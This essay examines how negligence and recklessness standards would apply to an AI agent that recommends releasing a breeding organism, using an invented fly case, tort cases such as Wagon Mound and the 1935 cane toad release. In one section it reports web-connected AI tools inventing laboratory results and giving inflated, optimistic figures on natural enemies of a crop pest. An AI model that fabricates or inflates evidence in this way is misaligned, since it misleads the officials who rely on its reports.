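# Foreseeability Standards for AI Agents That Propose Large Ecological Interventions

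## What is being judged: the interventions, the AI agents and the grades of fault

A foreseeability standard is a rule for deciding which harms an actor should have foreseen. Courts have long applied such standards to drivers, doctors and manufacturers. The same question could arise for an AI agent, a software system that plans and carries out tasks with little step-by-step direction. Such an agent might propose an ecological intervention, which is a deliberate change to a wild population or ecosystem, such as releasing an organism that will breed and spread. Mistakes in these interventions are hard to undo. If people act on the proposal and it causes unplanned damage, someone has to decide whether the damage resulted from an honest mistake, negligence or recklessness.

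In an invented case, a state agriculture department asks an AI agent for a permanent way to control an imported vine that is smothering the state's river forests. The agent reads several hundred papers and recommends a small fly from the vine's home range, whose larvae tunnel through the leaves. Two entomologists and a permitting official review and approve the proposal, and the department releases 5,000 flies. Within four years the imported vine is declining. Within seven, populations of a native vine in the same family have collapsed along the same rivers and in the state downstream, where nobody approved the release.

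### Releases that breed and spread

People can reverse much of what AI agents do. An engineer can roll back bad code, and a shop can refund a mistaken order. The fly is different because it reproduces. The department chose the first 5,000, but it can't control how many there will be in ten years or where they will live, and recalling them would mean finding every fertile one. The damage also appears late. By year seven, the department may have retired the agent that made the recommendation, and the officials who signed may have moved on. The size of an intervention therefore depends much more on how far its effects can spread than on the size of the first shipment.

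The fly is an example of classical biological control, which means releasing a natural enemy from abroad to suppress a pest or weed permanently. The reasoning is that an imported plant often thrives because the insects that eat it at home did not come with it. The danger is a non-target effect, meaning harm to a species the released organism was not supposed to affect. Cane toads in Australia are the notorious example. Undark (2025) describes how researchers now try to identify such risks before a release. They start with a candidate that attacks the target and has no record of attacking anything else. They then list the native and commercially important species it might also attack, such as plants genetically or chemically similar to the weed, and run host-range tests to see which species the candidate will attack or live on. Hariet Hinz of CABI, a non-profit that works on invasive species,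 told Undark that safety testing has improved a great deal since the 1990s, and contrasted it with a habit in the 1970s of "throwing out agents at the dozen".

A gene drive changes the target species itself. It is a genetic element that passes to more than half of a carrier's offspring, whereas an ordinary gene carried in one copy passes to half. A gene drive can therefore spread through a wild population even if it doesn't benefit the animals. A common laboratory design carries the instructions for a molecular cutter. In the cells that produce eggs or sperm, the cutter breaks the matching chromosome where the drive is missing, and the cell repairs the break by copying the drive into the gap.

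Biologists take small releases seriously because a drive can spread quickly from a few carriers. Suppose that every offspring of a carrier inherits the drive, that carriers are as healthy as other mosquitoes, and that mating is random. A mosquito then lacks the drive only if both its parents lacked it, so if a fraction *n* of one generation lacks the drive, *n*² of the next generation does. If one mosquito in a thousand carries the drive at first, the fraction without it after ten generations is 0.999 raised to the power 1,024, or about 0.36. About 64% of the population then carries the drive, whereas an ordinary gene with no advantage would still be rare. Real drives fall short of this ideal, but their spread can follow a similar curve.

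Developers mostly intend gene drives for use against malaria. A drive can either spread a trait that blocks the parasite or crash the mosquito population. Fredros Okumu, in Think Global Health's *As Malaria Spreads, Africa Needs Data on Gene-Edited Mosquitos*, writes that modest releases have decimated captive populations of Africa's main malaria mosquitoes in cages and large indoor enclosures. The Gene Drive Network (2026) reports that nobody has released a gene drive into the environment, and it expects no proposals for field trials for at least another five years. The modified mosquitoes that researchers have released in Burkina Faso did not carry gene drives. In one trial there, the insects were sterile and could not pass the change on, which made the trial temporary by design, according to Dialogue Earth's *Uganda weighs a radical malaria fix*. Errors are less serious in an intervention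 that dies out by itself than in one that perpetuates itself.

### What AI agents do in this field now

As of December 2026, no AI-proposed release of an organism into the wild is on public record. AI use could have gone unrecorded, since an entomologist who asks a chatbot for candidate insects leaves no public trace. Gene drives are still years from a field trial, so the first dispute over an AI-proposed release seems more likely to concern an insect or a predator.

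Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an association of leading AI developers, distinguishes agents from their underlying models by their planning, memory, use of outside tools and ability to carry out complex workflows by themselves. Agents of this sort already give advice on pests. *PestMA* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of three cooperating language-model agents. An "Editor" drafts the advice, a "Retriever" looks up what the draft is missing and a "Validator" checks the result. The researchers tested the system on 68 British scenarios covering 39 pest species, and scored only whether it decided correctly if an infestation needed action now. The correct decision depended on a threshold that the system had to find for itself. One beet cyst nematode egg or larva per gram of soil, for example, is below the threshold of two,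 so the farmer should wait. The system was right in 86.8% of cases (59 of 68) before validation and 92.6% (63 of 68) after.

That score is decent, but the test did not cover which treatment to use or what else the treatment might kill, so it is no evidence that such a system could vet the fly. Some designers want people involved even in routine advice. *Pezego-HITL* (2026), a design for agricultural advisers in Ghana, stores and reuses recommendations that experts have already approved, partly because ordinary language models can recommend banned pesticides or wrong doses.

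*Human versus machine*, by Wyckhuys, Akutse and colleagues, tested AI tools on a task much closer to the one in the invented case. In August and September 2025, the researchers asked three web-connected tools (ChatGPT, ScholarAI and DeepSeek) for figures on the natural enemies of the fall armyworm, a moth whose caterpillars attack maize. They compared the answers with a human review that Wyckhuys had led. For predators of the armyworm's eggs, the AI figures ranged from 19% below the published ones to 8,439% above them. ScholarAI and DeepSeek gave laboratory results for two parasitic wasps whose laboratory performance on this pest nobody has documented. The errors tended to be optimistic. ChatGPT performed best, and the researchers acknowledge that some discrepancies may be mistakes in the human review.

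Those models are more than a year old and better ones have replaced them. The study also measured how well natural enemies work, not what else they harm. But the kind of error matters for any later judgement of fault, because an official reading the proposal can't tell an invented figure from a real one, and an optimistic figure makes a release more likely to be approved.

In the laboratory, agents have gone further and run the experiments. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes a project with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks to find a cheaper recipe for making proteins in a mixture of cell parts instead of living cells. GPT-5 designed a batch of reactions, Ginkgo's software-controlled robots ran it, and the model analysed the data and designed the next batch. Over six rounds they tested more than 36,000 recipes and cut the cost by 40% against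 the best earlier result. People still handled reagents and improved protocols, and OpenAI notes that the result covers one protein and one production system.

This shows that a model can direct a long run of biological experiments, but a release would be very different. In the Ginkgo laboratory, a bad design used up one small well in a plastic plate, and the model could learn from it in the next round. An agent that proposes releasing the fly gets only one round, at full scale, and the results arrive years later. The software that screened each Ginkgo design checked only whether the robots could physically carry it out.

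AI has also designed things that replicate. Schneier (2026), in *AI Is Learning to Write Genetic Code*, quotes a news account of two models that generated about 700,000 designs for a virus that kills bacteria. Researchers picked 285 to build, and 16 worked. Berry Words (2026), in *AI medicine breakthrough*, reported that by November scientists had used AI-designed viruses to treat a patient with a life-threatening bacterial infection. This is the nearest precedent for a large ecological intervention proposed by AI, but it differs considerably because doctors gave the viruses to one patient, under medical care, and did not set out to change a wild population.

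### The grades of fault

The *Model Penal Code*, a template for criminal statutes that the American Law Institute issued in 1962, divides fault into four grades. These grades now dominate American criminal law, according to Antill (2022). Few failed releases would reach a criminal court, but the grades are still useful because they distinguish states of mind that the everyday word "carelessness" lumps together. They appear below from most to least blameworthy, followed by the absence of fault.

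| Grade | Test in section 2.02, for a harmful result | The fly and the native vine |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Causing the result is the actor's conscious object | The agent recommended the fly in order to destroy the native vine |
| Knowledge | The actor is aware that the result is practically certain | The agent wanted only the imported vine gone, but its own analysis treated the loss of the native one as practically certain |
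| Recklessness | The actor consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | The agent found a report of larvae feeding on the native vine and recommended the release without following it up |
| Negligence | The actor should be aware of such a risk and is not | The agent never checked whether the larvae eat the imported vine's native relatives |
| No fault | None of the above | The larvae ignored the native vine in sound tests, no known evidence pointed the other way, and the flies took to it all the same |

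Each grade of fault applies to a particular result. In every row of the table, the agent purposely suppressed the imported vine; the dispute is about the native one. Under section 2.02(5), proof of a higher grade satisfies any requirement for a lower one, so a judge who is sure the agent was at least negligent need not first decide whether it was reckless. Scholars disagree about whether a higher grade always means more blame. An agent that knowingly destroys one roadside patch of a native plant has arguably done less wrong than one that recklessly risks the whole species.

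The most important distinction here is between recklessness and negligence. An actor is reckless if it is aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and goes ahead anyway. It is negligent if it fails to notice a serious risk that a reasonable actor in the same position would have noticed. The same risk can fall under either grade, depending on whether the actor noticed it. Awareness of a risk does not by itself make a decision reckless, because the risk must also be unjustifiable, and every release carries some known risk, as does leaving the imported vine to smother the forest.

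The *Model Penal Code* requires a "gross deviation" from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave for both grades. Civil courts can find negligence for a smaller deviation. New Jersey's criminal code, reproduced in Justia's *2022 New Jersey Revised Statutes*, adopts the wording and warns readers not to confuse it with the civil standard. An agent found not criminally negligent could therefore still have been careless in the ordinary sense.

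An honest mistake is harm that the agent did not foresee even though it made the inquiry the stakes called for and ignored no known warning. Under section 2.04, a mistake of fact excuses only if it rules out the state of mind that the offence requires, so an agent that sincerely believes the fly is harmless can still be negligent if it never checked. Under section 2.02(7), a person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless the person actually believes the opposite. An agent that estimated a 95% chance that native vines grew at the release sites, but did not open the maps to check, could not claim ignorance of the vines.

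All of these tests apply to the decision, not the outcome. The collapse of the native vine does not prove fault, since the bottom row of the table ends in the same collapse as the top one. A good outcome is not a defence either. If the agent had skipped the same checks but the fly had happened to dislike the native vine, the conduct would have been just as careless, though probably nobody would have investigated.

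Investigators find this hard to keep in mind because of hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was once it is known. Suppose the agent's files contain 400 pages of notes, and one line on page 212 records that the two vines belong to the same family. Someone who has just seen the dead riverbanks will read that line as an obvious warning. On the day of the decision it was one fact among thousands, and perhaps one that the host-range tests had already dealt with. Section 2.02 offers some protection because it measures an actor's failure against "the circumstances known to him", which excludes anything discovered later. But a negligent actor's ignorance is itself what is being judged, so the investigator must also ask what a proper search would have found at the time.

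### Calling an AI agent reckless

"Consciously disregards" is awkward to apply to software. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, see little reason at present to think that AI agents have experiences, and hold that chatbots lack a unified self. They argue that we can still hold AI agents to norms. On their account, agency comes in degrees, along dimensions such as representing the environment, pursuing goals, planning and learning from failed expectations. Corporations already have enough agency for the law to regulate and penalise them as units, though nobody supposes that a corporation has a psyche of its own. The *Model Penal Code* likewise lets "person" include a corporation where relevant.

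The comparison is imperfect because a court that finds a company knew of a danger can usually point to an employee who knew, and an AI agent has no such employee. "Reckless" therefore needs a meaning that assumes less about the agent and that an investigator can check. An agent's conduct is reckless in this sense if the system had registered a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in a form that could have changed its recommendation, and it recommended the release anyway. This definition leaves open whether the agent has a mind, whether it can deserve punishment, and whether its developer is legally liable.

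## Setting the standard: how exactly the harm had to be foreseen, and by whom

Whether the collapse of the native vine was foreseeable depends on how precisely the harm is described and whose foresight is used as the standard. Almost anyone could have predicted that a foreign insect might do "some ecological harm", but nobody could have predicted the exact rivers and years. The standard could be the foresight of an ordinary entomologist, a world authority, or a machine that has read the whole literature. Two lawyers who agree on every fact about the fly could still reach opposite answers because they made these choices differently.

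### How precisely to describe the harm

The leading cases arose from one fire. In 1951, engineers on the *Wagon Mound*, a ship in Sydney Harbour, carelessly let a large amount of furnace oil overflow into the water. The oil drifted to a nearby wharf and the ships moored there, and on the afternoon of 1 November it caught fire and did extensive damage, according to Justia's *Overseas Tankship v. Miller Steamship Co. (Wagon Mound No. 2)*. Hot metal from welding at the wharf had probably lit some floating cotton waste.

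The owners of the wharf sued first. The oil had also fouled their slipways, which anyone could have foreseen. Under the English rule of the time, that damage was enough to make the ship's operators liable for all the direct results of their carelessness, foreseeable or not. The Privy Council in London, which then heard final appeals from Australian states, rejected that rule in 1961. The wharf's owners lost because the trial judge had found that the operators could not reasonably have known that furnace oil would burn on water. Legal Helpdesk Lawyers' *Overseas Tankship (U.K.) Ltd v Morts Dock & Engineering Company Ltd* (1961) quotes the new test, which requires the harm to be "of such a kind as the reasonable man should have foreseen".

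A "kind" of damage has to be narrower than "damage to the wharf", which covers both fouling and fire, but it can be broader than the exact chain of events. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), a boy knocked a paraffin lamp into an open manhole and an explosion burned him. Nobody could have foreseen the explosion, but burns from an unguarded lamp were foreseeable, so he won. In *Doughty v Turner* (1964), a cover slid into a vat of molten chemicals, reacted in a way nobody knew was possible, and caused an eruption that burned a worker. He lost because the court treated the eruption as different from a foreseeable splash. If the judges had described his injury as "burns from hot liquid", he would probably have won.

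The loss of the native vine passes or fails in the same way, depending on the description.

| Description of the harm | Foreseeable before the release? | Precaution it points to |
|---|---|---|
| Some ecological harm | Yes, as with any release | None in particular |
| Harm to a native plant | Yes, since the fly eats plants | A general look at the local flora |
| Feeding on relatives of the imported vine | Yes, since plant-eating insects often accept close relatives of their usual host | Host-range tests on the native relatives |
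| Collapse of this native vine | Only if a test or an earlier record pointed to it | Further tests on this species, or no release |
| Collapse within seven years, on these rivers and in the next state | No | None |

"Feeding on relatives of the imported vine" is the best match for a *Wagon Mound* "kind". Fire and fouling differ partly because people guard against them differently, and the host-range test is a specific precaution against feeding on relatives. It therefore makes sense to describe the harm at the level where a competent actor could have guarded against it. Describing harm this way doesn't always favour the same side. Suppose the fly had ignored the native vine, but mats of dead imported vine had washed downstream and smothered a bed of native mussels. That is still "harm to native species", but no host-range test would have caught it. The investigator would have to ask whether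 people in the field already recognised the danger of killing so much of the vine so quickly.

The owners of two of the burned ships later sued over the same fire and won in 1966. On the evidence in their case, the ship's officers would have known that such oil could catch fire on water, though only in very exceptional circumstances. Spilling the oil had no benefit to weigh against that risk. Lord Reid, giving the Privy Council's judgment, held that a reasonable engineer would not ignore even a small risk if it was not far-fetched and cost nothing to remove.

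He also explained why the evidence had changed. The wharf's owners had allowed welding above the oil. If they had proved that a fire was foreseeable, they would also have proved their own carelessness, which at that time would have defeated their claim. The first case's finding that the fire was unforeseeable therefore partly reflected what the parties had wanted to prove. The same could happen with the fly. If the department sued the agent's developer, it would have little reason to argue that the danger to native relatives was obvious, because its own entomologists had approved the release.

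### Broad categories of harm for AI agents

With an AI agent, someone has to predict what the agent will do as well as what the insect will do. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) addresses the agent's behavior in American negligence claims against developers whose agents injure people while working with little or no human oversight. Abungu expects injured people to describe the risk in general terms, and developers to reply that nobody could have foreseen the particular chain of events.

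Abungu argues that developers chose the unpredictability. Engineers always leave some things out of a design. The designer of a coffee machine specifies that water and beans go in and coffee comes out, but not where the beans come from. AI developers make a similar "abstraction choice" when they set a goal and let training find a way to reach it. They could use simpler models that people can read, such as decision trees, but these perform worse. They also choose how much control to give up. Abungu thinks a developer who accepted opacity in exchange for performance should not be able to use the opacity as a defence.

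Abungu considers three counterarguments. The first is that complex AI systems are unpredictable by nature, whatever the designer chooses. Abungu replies that developers choose to build at that level of complexity, and that this choice is harder to excuse when they ignore known risks. The second is that AI companies spend money on making models easier to interpret. Abungu sees this as a reaction to problems the companies created, and one that still comes second to performance. The third is that it is reasonable to build AI the way the whole industry does, but courts have often found that an industry's customs fell short of reasonable care.

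The reply about complexity is the least convincing. A decision tree can't read several hundred papers about a fly, so the alternative to an opaque agent may be no agent. Using the opaque agent is still a choice, but that choice is harder to condemn if the agent does a lot of good.

The legal reform that Abungu proposes is narrower than the argument behind it. Foreseeability comes up at three stages of an American negligence case:

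- **Duty:** the judge decides whether the defendant owed the injured person any care.
- **Breach:** the jury decides whether the defendant's conduct was careless.
- **Proximate cause:** the jury decides whether the injury was closely enough connected to the risk that made the conduct careless.

Abungu would change only the duty stage, where states differ. Courts in Oregon effectively presume that the harm was foreseeable, and Abungu would leave that alone. Courts in Iowa and Nebraska also start from a presumption, but policy reasons can defeat it, and Abungu would limit those reasons to extraordinary ones such as national security. In New York, judges examine the facts of each case at this stage, so a claim can fail before a jury hears it. Abungu would have such courts treat any personal injury as foreseeable if it results from the misuse, malfunction or misalignment of the developer's agent.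 Misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what people intended.

In Abungu's example, a hospital's scheduling agent wrongly moves a heart patient down the surgery list, and the patient dies. Under the case-by-case approach, the developer might get the claim dismissed by showing that nobody could have predicted that particular error. The claim would go ahead under the broad category, but the developer could still win at the breach stage by showing careful design, testing and deployment, or at the proximate cause stage by showing that the death was too remote from any carelessness.

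Abungu leaves those two stages alone because they already work case by case without demanding too much precision. The legal scholar Jonathan Cardi illustrates breach with two friends who get equally drunk and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers, but they were equally negligent because they took the same risks. Proximate cause then excludes some injuries from liability, such as those of an unforeseeable type or to someone outside the zone of foreseeable risk. That zone is large for the fly because a breeding insect can spread to anywhere it can survive, so the state downstream could hardly count as an unforeseeable victim.

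Abungu argues that the reform covers only a small class of cases and that careful developers would keep their defences, in response to possible objections that it would unsettle the law or discourage useful innovation.

Abungu's argument is difficult to extend to ecological harm. Abungu limits the category to personal injury, partly because the law gives people's bodies special protection, which a wild vine does not have. The limit also stops the category from growing without end. In addition, the argument covers only the unpredictability that came from the developer's choice of an agent whose reasoning is hard to follow, not the unpredictability of the fly's appetite. If the agent left the native relatives out of its tests because of a strange planning failure, the developer could not plead surprise under Abungu's argument. If the agent arranged sound tests and the fly attacked the native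 vine anyway, the agent's opacity did not contribute to the harm.

Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, reaches a similar rule without relying on opacity. Negligence requires only that the category of harm be foreseeable, and it is well known that AI systems make errors. Herbosch thinks the resulting harms are easy to identify because current AI is "weak", meaning it handles specific tasks. A self-driving car, for instance, may crash. He accepts that more general systems might cause kinds of harm that nobody could predict.

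That caveat already matters, because Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* describes the models behind today's agents as "polymathic", able to work across many commercial, social and military fields. But Herbosch's rule still works in the fly case, because the task narrows the possibilities. It is foreseeable that an agent asked to choose an insect could choose a harmful one.

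Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, would loosen the test at the proximate cause stage, with a "capacious concept of foreseeability". As Abungu summarises it, developers would be liable if they could reasonably have anticipated the general risk, even if not the specific harm. A jury could still find the harm to the smothered mussels too remote under Abungu's scheme, but the developer would find that harder to argue under Weil's.

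Weil also warns against reading too much into the outcome. In the interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (Filan, 2024), he argues that courts should ask how much risk the people who trained and deployed a system should have expected when they made those decisions. The way the system failed is some evidence of what they should have known, but they did not know it would fail that way.

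### If some ecological harm is always foreseeable

Under a broad category such as "ecological harm," some harm is foreseeable whenever anyone releases an organism. If that were enough for fault, every release that went wrong would be negligent, and an agent could be sure of avoiding fault only by never recommending a release. The legal scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating make a related objection to removing foreseeability from the duty stage. They argue that liability for unforeseeable harm is unlikely to make anyone more careful, because people can't guard against what they can't anticipate.

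Abungu replies that foreseeability would still matter at the breach and proximate cause stages. A low bar at the duty stage also lets injured people have their claims heard, and it may encourage general precautions, such as building more transparent models.

The point about later stages is a good answer for a court, but it doesn't help an agent choosing between two insects. The point about general caution helps more, because some precautions work against harms that nobody has named. A small trial with sterile insects limits the damage whatever the insects eat, and so does a plan to pause after the first release and check for unexpected effects. Knowing only that "something may go wrong" is a reason to take such precautions, especially when they are cheap.

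A broad description of the foreseeable harm can establish that the agent had a duty to inquire, but not that the loss of a particular species was negligent. To show that the inquiry fell short, an investigator needs a description narrow enough to identify the missing step, such as a test on the imported vine's native relatives.

### Whose knowledge counts

The second *Wagon Mound* case depended on what a competent ship's engineer would have realised, which is more than a passer-by would have. Courts usually judge professionals this way. Herbosch applies the same approach to people who use AI, so a doctor who uses an AI agent is held to the standard of a reasonably competent doctor, not a higher one. Developers are professionals too and in principle face a high standard, although courts have hesitated to apply it to programmers.

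Suppose the only warning about the fly was a 1987 note in Portuguese, in a regional museum's bulletin, that recorded the larvae on a garden plant closely related to the native vine. An ordinary entomologist would probably have missed the note. The leading specialist on this family of flies would have known it, and an AI agent with access to the digitised literature could have found it in seconds. The harm was therefore unforeseeable by the ordinary entomologist's standard and foreseeable by the other two.

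Under European product law, a manufacturer can escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. In *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997), Advocate General Tesauro, an adviser to the European Court of Justice, set the standard at the most advanced knowledge but excluded knowledge that was inaccessible. His example was research published only in Chinese, in a local journal in Manchuria. The court agreed that knowledge counts only if it was accessible. Much more research is accessible to an AI agent that reads Chinese and Portuguese as easily as English.

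American law already offers some support for holding such an agent to the higher standard. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law, treats an actor's superior skill or knowledge as part of what determines reasonable care. A leading specialist can't excuse ignoring a danger by showing that an average colleague would have missed it. The ordinary standard is also forgiving partly because people have limited time to read. An agent can check another thousand papers with little effort, so on Lord Reid's reasoning its failure to do so is hard to excuse. People also use these agents largely because they can read more than any person.

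The first objection is that a model may not have "read" the museum note in any useful sense, since it may have processed the note once in training and be unable to recall it. A model may also recall things that do not exist. Two of the tools that Wyckhuys and colleagues tested supplied nonexistent laboratory results for parasitic wasps. Hindsight bias is also a bigger problem with AI agents, because among millions of papers at least one will seem to warn of almost any disaster. If one obscure sentence were always enough to make a harm foreseeable, almost none of an agent's mistakes would count as honest.

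Ramakrishnan adds what he calls the baseline problem. If courts compare a diagnostic model's error rate with that of doctors, and most doctors already use the model, it automatically meets the standard because the doctors' errors are largely its own. If courts compare it with other AI systems, they have to choose between those with the same design, the same computing power or the same job. He finds no principled way to choose, and argues that courts should judge the developer's care rather than the model's.

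He also gives an example in which foreseeability should not be judged by the information the model had. A model identifies a poisonous mushroom as edible for a user because its developer connected it to an unreliable database. The model's answer may have been reasonable given its information, but the developer may still have been careless in supplying that information.

The baseline problem is serious for a standard built on average error rates, but less so for one that concerns the inquiry itself, because an investigator can judge a search without comparing the agent with anyone else. The fairest approach is to hold the agent to a higher standard for finding evidence than for interpreting it, since its advantage is in finding it. The investigator can ask whether a sensible search, designed without knowledge of the outcome, would have found the museum note. Such a search would cover the fly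 and its close relatives, in every language the agent can read.

The standard for interpretation is different, because reading more papers does not settle what one garden record means for a wild population. The agent should interpret such evidence as well as a good specialist would. That specialist might not have predicted a collapse from that record, but would have asked for a host-range test on the native vine.

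This could put a department that uses AI at a disadvantage, since its agent would have to find warnings that a department relying on people could be excused for missing. Herbosch points out that failing to use AI may be negligent where AI with proper oversight outperforms people, so the disadvantage may not last. As these tools become common, a competent entomologist will be expected to find the museum note too.

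The officials who approve a proposal are in a different position from the agent. Rane (2026), in *The Foreseeability Paradox*, argues that people are bad at predicting AI errors because they interpret AI systems as they interpret one another, relying on shared experience that an AI lacks. A system's creators could foresee more if they tested it properly, but they currently have little incentive to. It would be unfair to expect a permitting official to guess which figure in a fluent proposal is invented.

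The official can still foresee that some figures will be wrong. Herbosch considers cases where an AI system proposes a radically new approach that its user cannot check independently. The question then is whether the user was negligent in the circumstances to adopt the suggestion. An official who could not verify the agent's claim that the fly was safe for native vines could still have asked to see test results.

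### How environmental law sets the standard

Laws written for environmental harm make these choices differently. The US National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the "reasonably foreseeable environmental effects" of major actions before they take them. Congress added that wording in 2023. The Act would matter for the fly because releasing an imported insect normally requires a federal permit. It governs only the study, so an agency may approve a harmful project if it has examined the harm properly.

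For years, government-wide regulations defined an effect as reasonably foreseeable if it was likely enough that a person of ordinary prudence would take it into account. The White House Council on Environmental Quality withdrew those regulations in 2025, which left agencies to rely on the statute and their own procedures.

In the same year, the Supreme Court narrowed what agencies must study. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of a basin in Utah. A lower court had faulted the agency for not examining enough of the effects of extra drilling and refining. The Supreme Court reversed without dissent. It held that agencies need not study the effects of separate projects, even when those effects are foreseeable, and that courts should give agencies substantial deference on how far a study goes.

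The majority opinion still covers effects of the project itself that appear later or elsewhere, such as runoff that harms fish downriver. Flies that multiply and spread into the next state are much closer to the runoff than to the oil wells. If clearing the imported vine encouraged someone to build houses on the riverbank, the agency could probably leave the houses out of its study. Because courts now defer so much, a study that survives a legal challenge is only weak evidence that the department took reasonable care.

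The European Union's Environmental Crime Directive of 2024 requires member states to treat certain conduct as criminal, including some releases of invasive species that the EU has officially listed. They had until 21 May 2026 to put it into national law. The conduct must be unlawful, so foreseeable harm alone is not enough. Conduct under a permit still counts as unlawful if someone obtained the permit by fraud, or if the permit clearly breaches the legal requirements. For many of the offences, "serious negligence" is enough for criminal liability. The directive does not define that phrase, so national courts will largely decide whose knowledge counts.

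The proposed international crime of ecocide sets the most demanding test. In 2021, a panel of legal experts convened by the Stop Ecocide Foundation defined it as "unlawful or wanton acts" committed with knowledge that they are substantially likely to cause severe and either widespread or long-term damage to the environment. An act is "wanton" if it is done with reckless disregard for damage that would be clearly excessive compared with the expected social and economic benefits. Vanuatu, Fiji and Samoa formally proposed in 2024 that the International Criminal Court adopt the crime, but its member states have not done so.

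The panel described the harm broadly, as damage to "the environment", without naming any species or mechanism. That breadth causes less trouble than it would in a negligence case, because the actor must have known that severe damage was substantially likely. Someone who knew only that any release might do some harm would not meet this standard. A department that never learned of the museum note would not meet it either, even if it could easily have found the note.

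## Reconstructing what could be known: the cane toad release of 1935

Before investigators can say what someone should have foreseen, they must establish what that person could have known at the time. The cane toad is a good practice case because many of the records survive and the outcome is so notorious that it affects every reading of them. In 1935 Queensland's Bureau of Sugar Experiment Stations, a state research body for the sugar industry, imported a large toad native to Central and South America. Its scientists hoped it would eat the native beetles whose grubs were killing sugar cane at the roots. According to the National Museum of Australia, the toads had no appreciable effect on the beetles. The toads spread across northern Australia, where their poison killed many of the native predators that tried to eat them.

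The method is to establish the date of the decision, collect the information that was published or that the people involved had by then, list the cheap tests they could have run, and exclude anything learned later.

### Fixing the date

The bureau had planned to release the toads by March 1935, before any had reached Queensland and so before it could test anything there. *Giant Toads* (1935), a Brisbane telegram of 21 March printed in New Zealand's Timaru Herald, reported that the bureau would try to breed the toads and then release the first generation. On 19 August, the bureau's entomologist Reginald Mungomery and his assistant James Buzacott released 2,400 young toads around Gordonvale, in the north of the state.

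If the investigator took March as the cut-off, the bureau could ignore whatever it learned in the next five months. A fairer cut-off is 19 August, the last date on which the bureau could still have stopped the release. The same rule applies to the hypothetical fly. If the agent recommends the fly in January and the department releases it in June, a warning published in March counts against the department, but against the agent only if it was supposed to keep monitoring the literature.

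The federal government banned further releases in late 1935 and lifted the ban in September 1936, and the bureau then released toads throughout the sugar districts. These later releases were a second decision, and they need their own cut-off and finding because everyone involved knew more by then. Most of the 1935 dates below come from Queensland Historical Atlas' *Introducing the cane toad*, and the date the ban ended comes from PestSmart's *How did the cane toad arrive in Australia*.

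| Date | Event | Evidence for which decision? |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 | Alan Dodd records when cane beetles mate and lay eggs near Gordonvale | Both |
| 1926 | Biologists release an imported moth against prickly pear, an invasive cactus | Both |
| 1932 | Raquel Dexter reports that toads in Puerto Rico eat cane beetles; Cyril Pemberton takes toads from there to Hawaii | Both |
| 1934 | Mungomery warns that a false step in biological control could be disastrous | Both |
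| 1 June 1935 | Mungomery, Pemberton and a colleague collect 102 toads in Honolulu | Both |
| **19 August 1935** | **The bureau releases 2,400 toads** | |
| After 13 September 1935 | Walter Froggatt hears of the release and objects | Second only |
| November or December 1935 | The federal government bans further releases | Second only |
| **September 1936** | **The prime minister lifts the ban under industry pressure, and wider releases follow** | |
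| 1938 | A newspaper discusses a report of a poisoned greyhound | Neither |
| 1975 | Biologists publish the first survey of harm to native animals | Neither |

The timing of Froggatt's warning matters because, if the bureau had heard and ignored it before the first release, that would be evidence of recklessness. Froggatt, a retired chief entomologist of New South Wales, predicted that the toad "may become as great a pest as the rabbit or cactus". PestSmart dates his concerns only to "around this time", but the Queensland Historical Atlas gives a firmer sequence. Pemberton, an entomologist for Hawaii's sugar planters, came to Queensland for a congress and visited the bureau's toads with the other delegates on 13 September. He then went to Sydney and spoke to Froggatt in favour of the release, and Froggatt urged caution. The warning therefore came at least 25 days after the first release.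 Froggatt could have read about the plan earlier, since newspapers had reported it in March, but the Atlas records no earlier objection.

The sources conflict on what happened next. The Atlas puts Froggatt's published paper before the ban, but the paper is dated 1936. PestSmart dates the ban to December, but *Toad Army Lands* (Miller, 2012) reproduces a newspaper report of 29 November 1935 in which cane growers were already protesting against it. Froggatt presumably lobbied first and published later, and officials may have announced the ban before it took effect. An investigator can leave both points open, because neither affects whether the warning or the ban falls before or after a cut-off.

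### What the bureau had in hand

The scientific case for the toad came largely from one paper. According to *Australia’s Amphibian Apocalypse*, a blog history of the affair, Dexter told a sugar congress in Puerto Rico in 1932 that she had dissected the stomachs of 301 toads and found they were eating cane beetles. Her dissections could not show that toads had reduced the number of beetles, because nobody had counted the beetles before the toads arrived. A few bad breeding seasons could have caused the same decline. A careful reader could have spotted that gap in 1932.

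Queensland's beetles also behaved differently from Puerto Rico's. As the toads arrived, a Rockhampton newspaper that Miller quotes explained that Puerto Rican beetles returned to the soil every morning, where toads could catch them. Queensland's greyback beetles spent about 14 days in the trees between emerging from the ground and returning to lay eggs. The newspaper concluded that only further observation, once the toads were established "in numbers", would show whether they could reach enough beetles, which meant using the release itself as the test.

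The bureau didn't have to learn this from a newspaper, because its entomologists had studied the beetles for about 25 years. In 1920, Dodd watched them mate at dusk and lay eggs before dawn. According to the blog, his notes imply that a predator would have about half an hour at each end of the night to catch the beetles.

The most revealing evidence about the poison comes from Mungomery himself. The Atlas describes how he and his companions avoided the poison glands on the toads' backs as they caught them in Honolulu. In a paper for the Brisbane congress, he argued for breeding toads in a pen because it kept out snakes, birds and other animals that were "sure to prey on" the eggs, tadpoles or toads. So he expected native animals to eat an animal that he evidently knew was poisonous. The congress opened a week after the release, so the paper falls after the cut-off. But it describes a pen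 that Buzacott had built by June, so it is still good evidence of what Mungomery believed in August. Other documents from after the cut-off can be used in the same way, except to show that someone knew something first discovered later.

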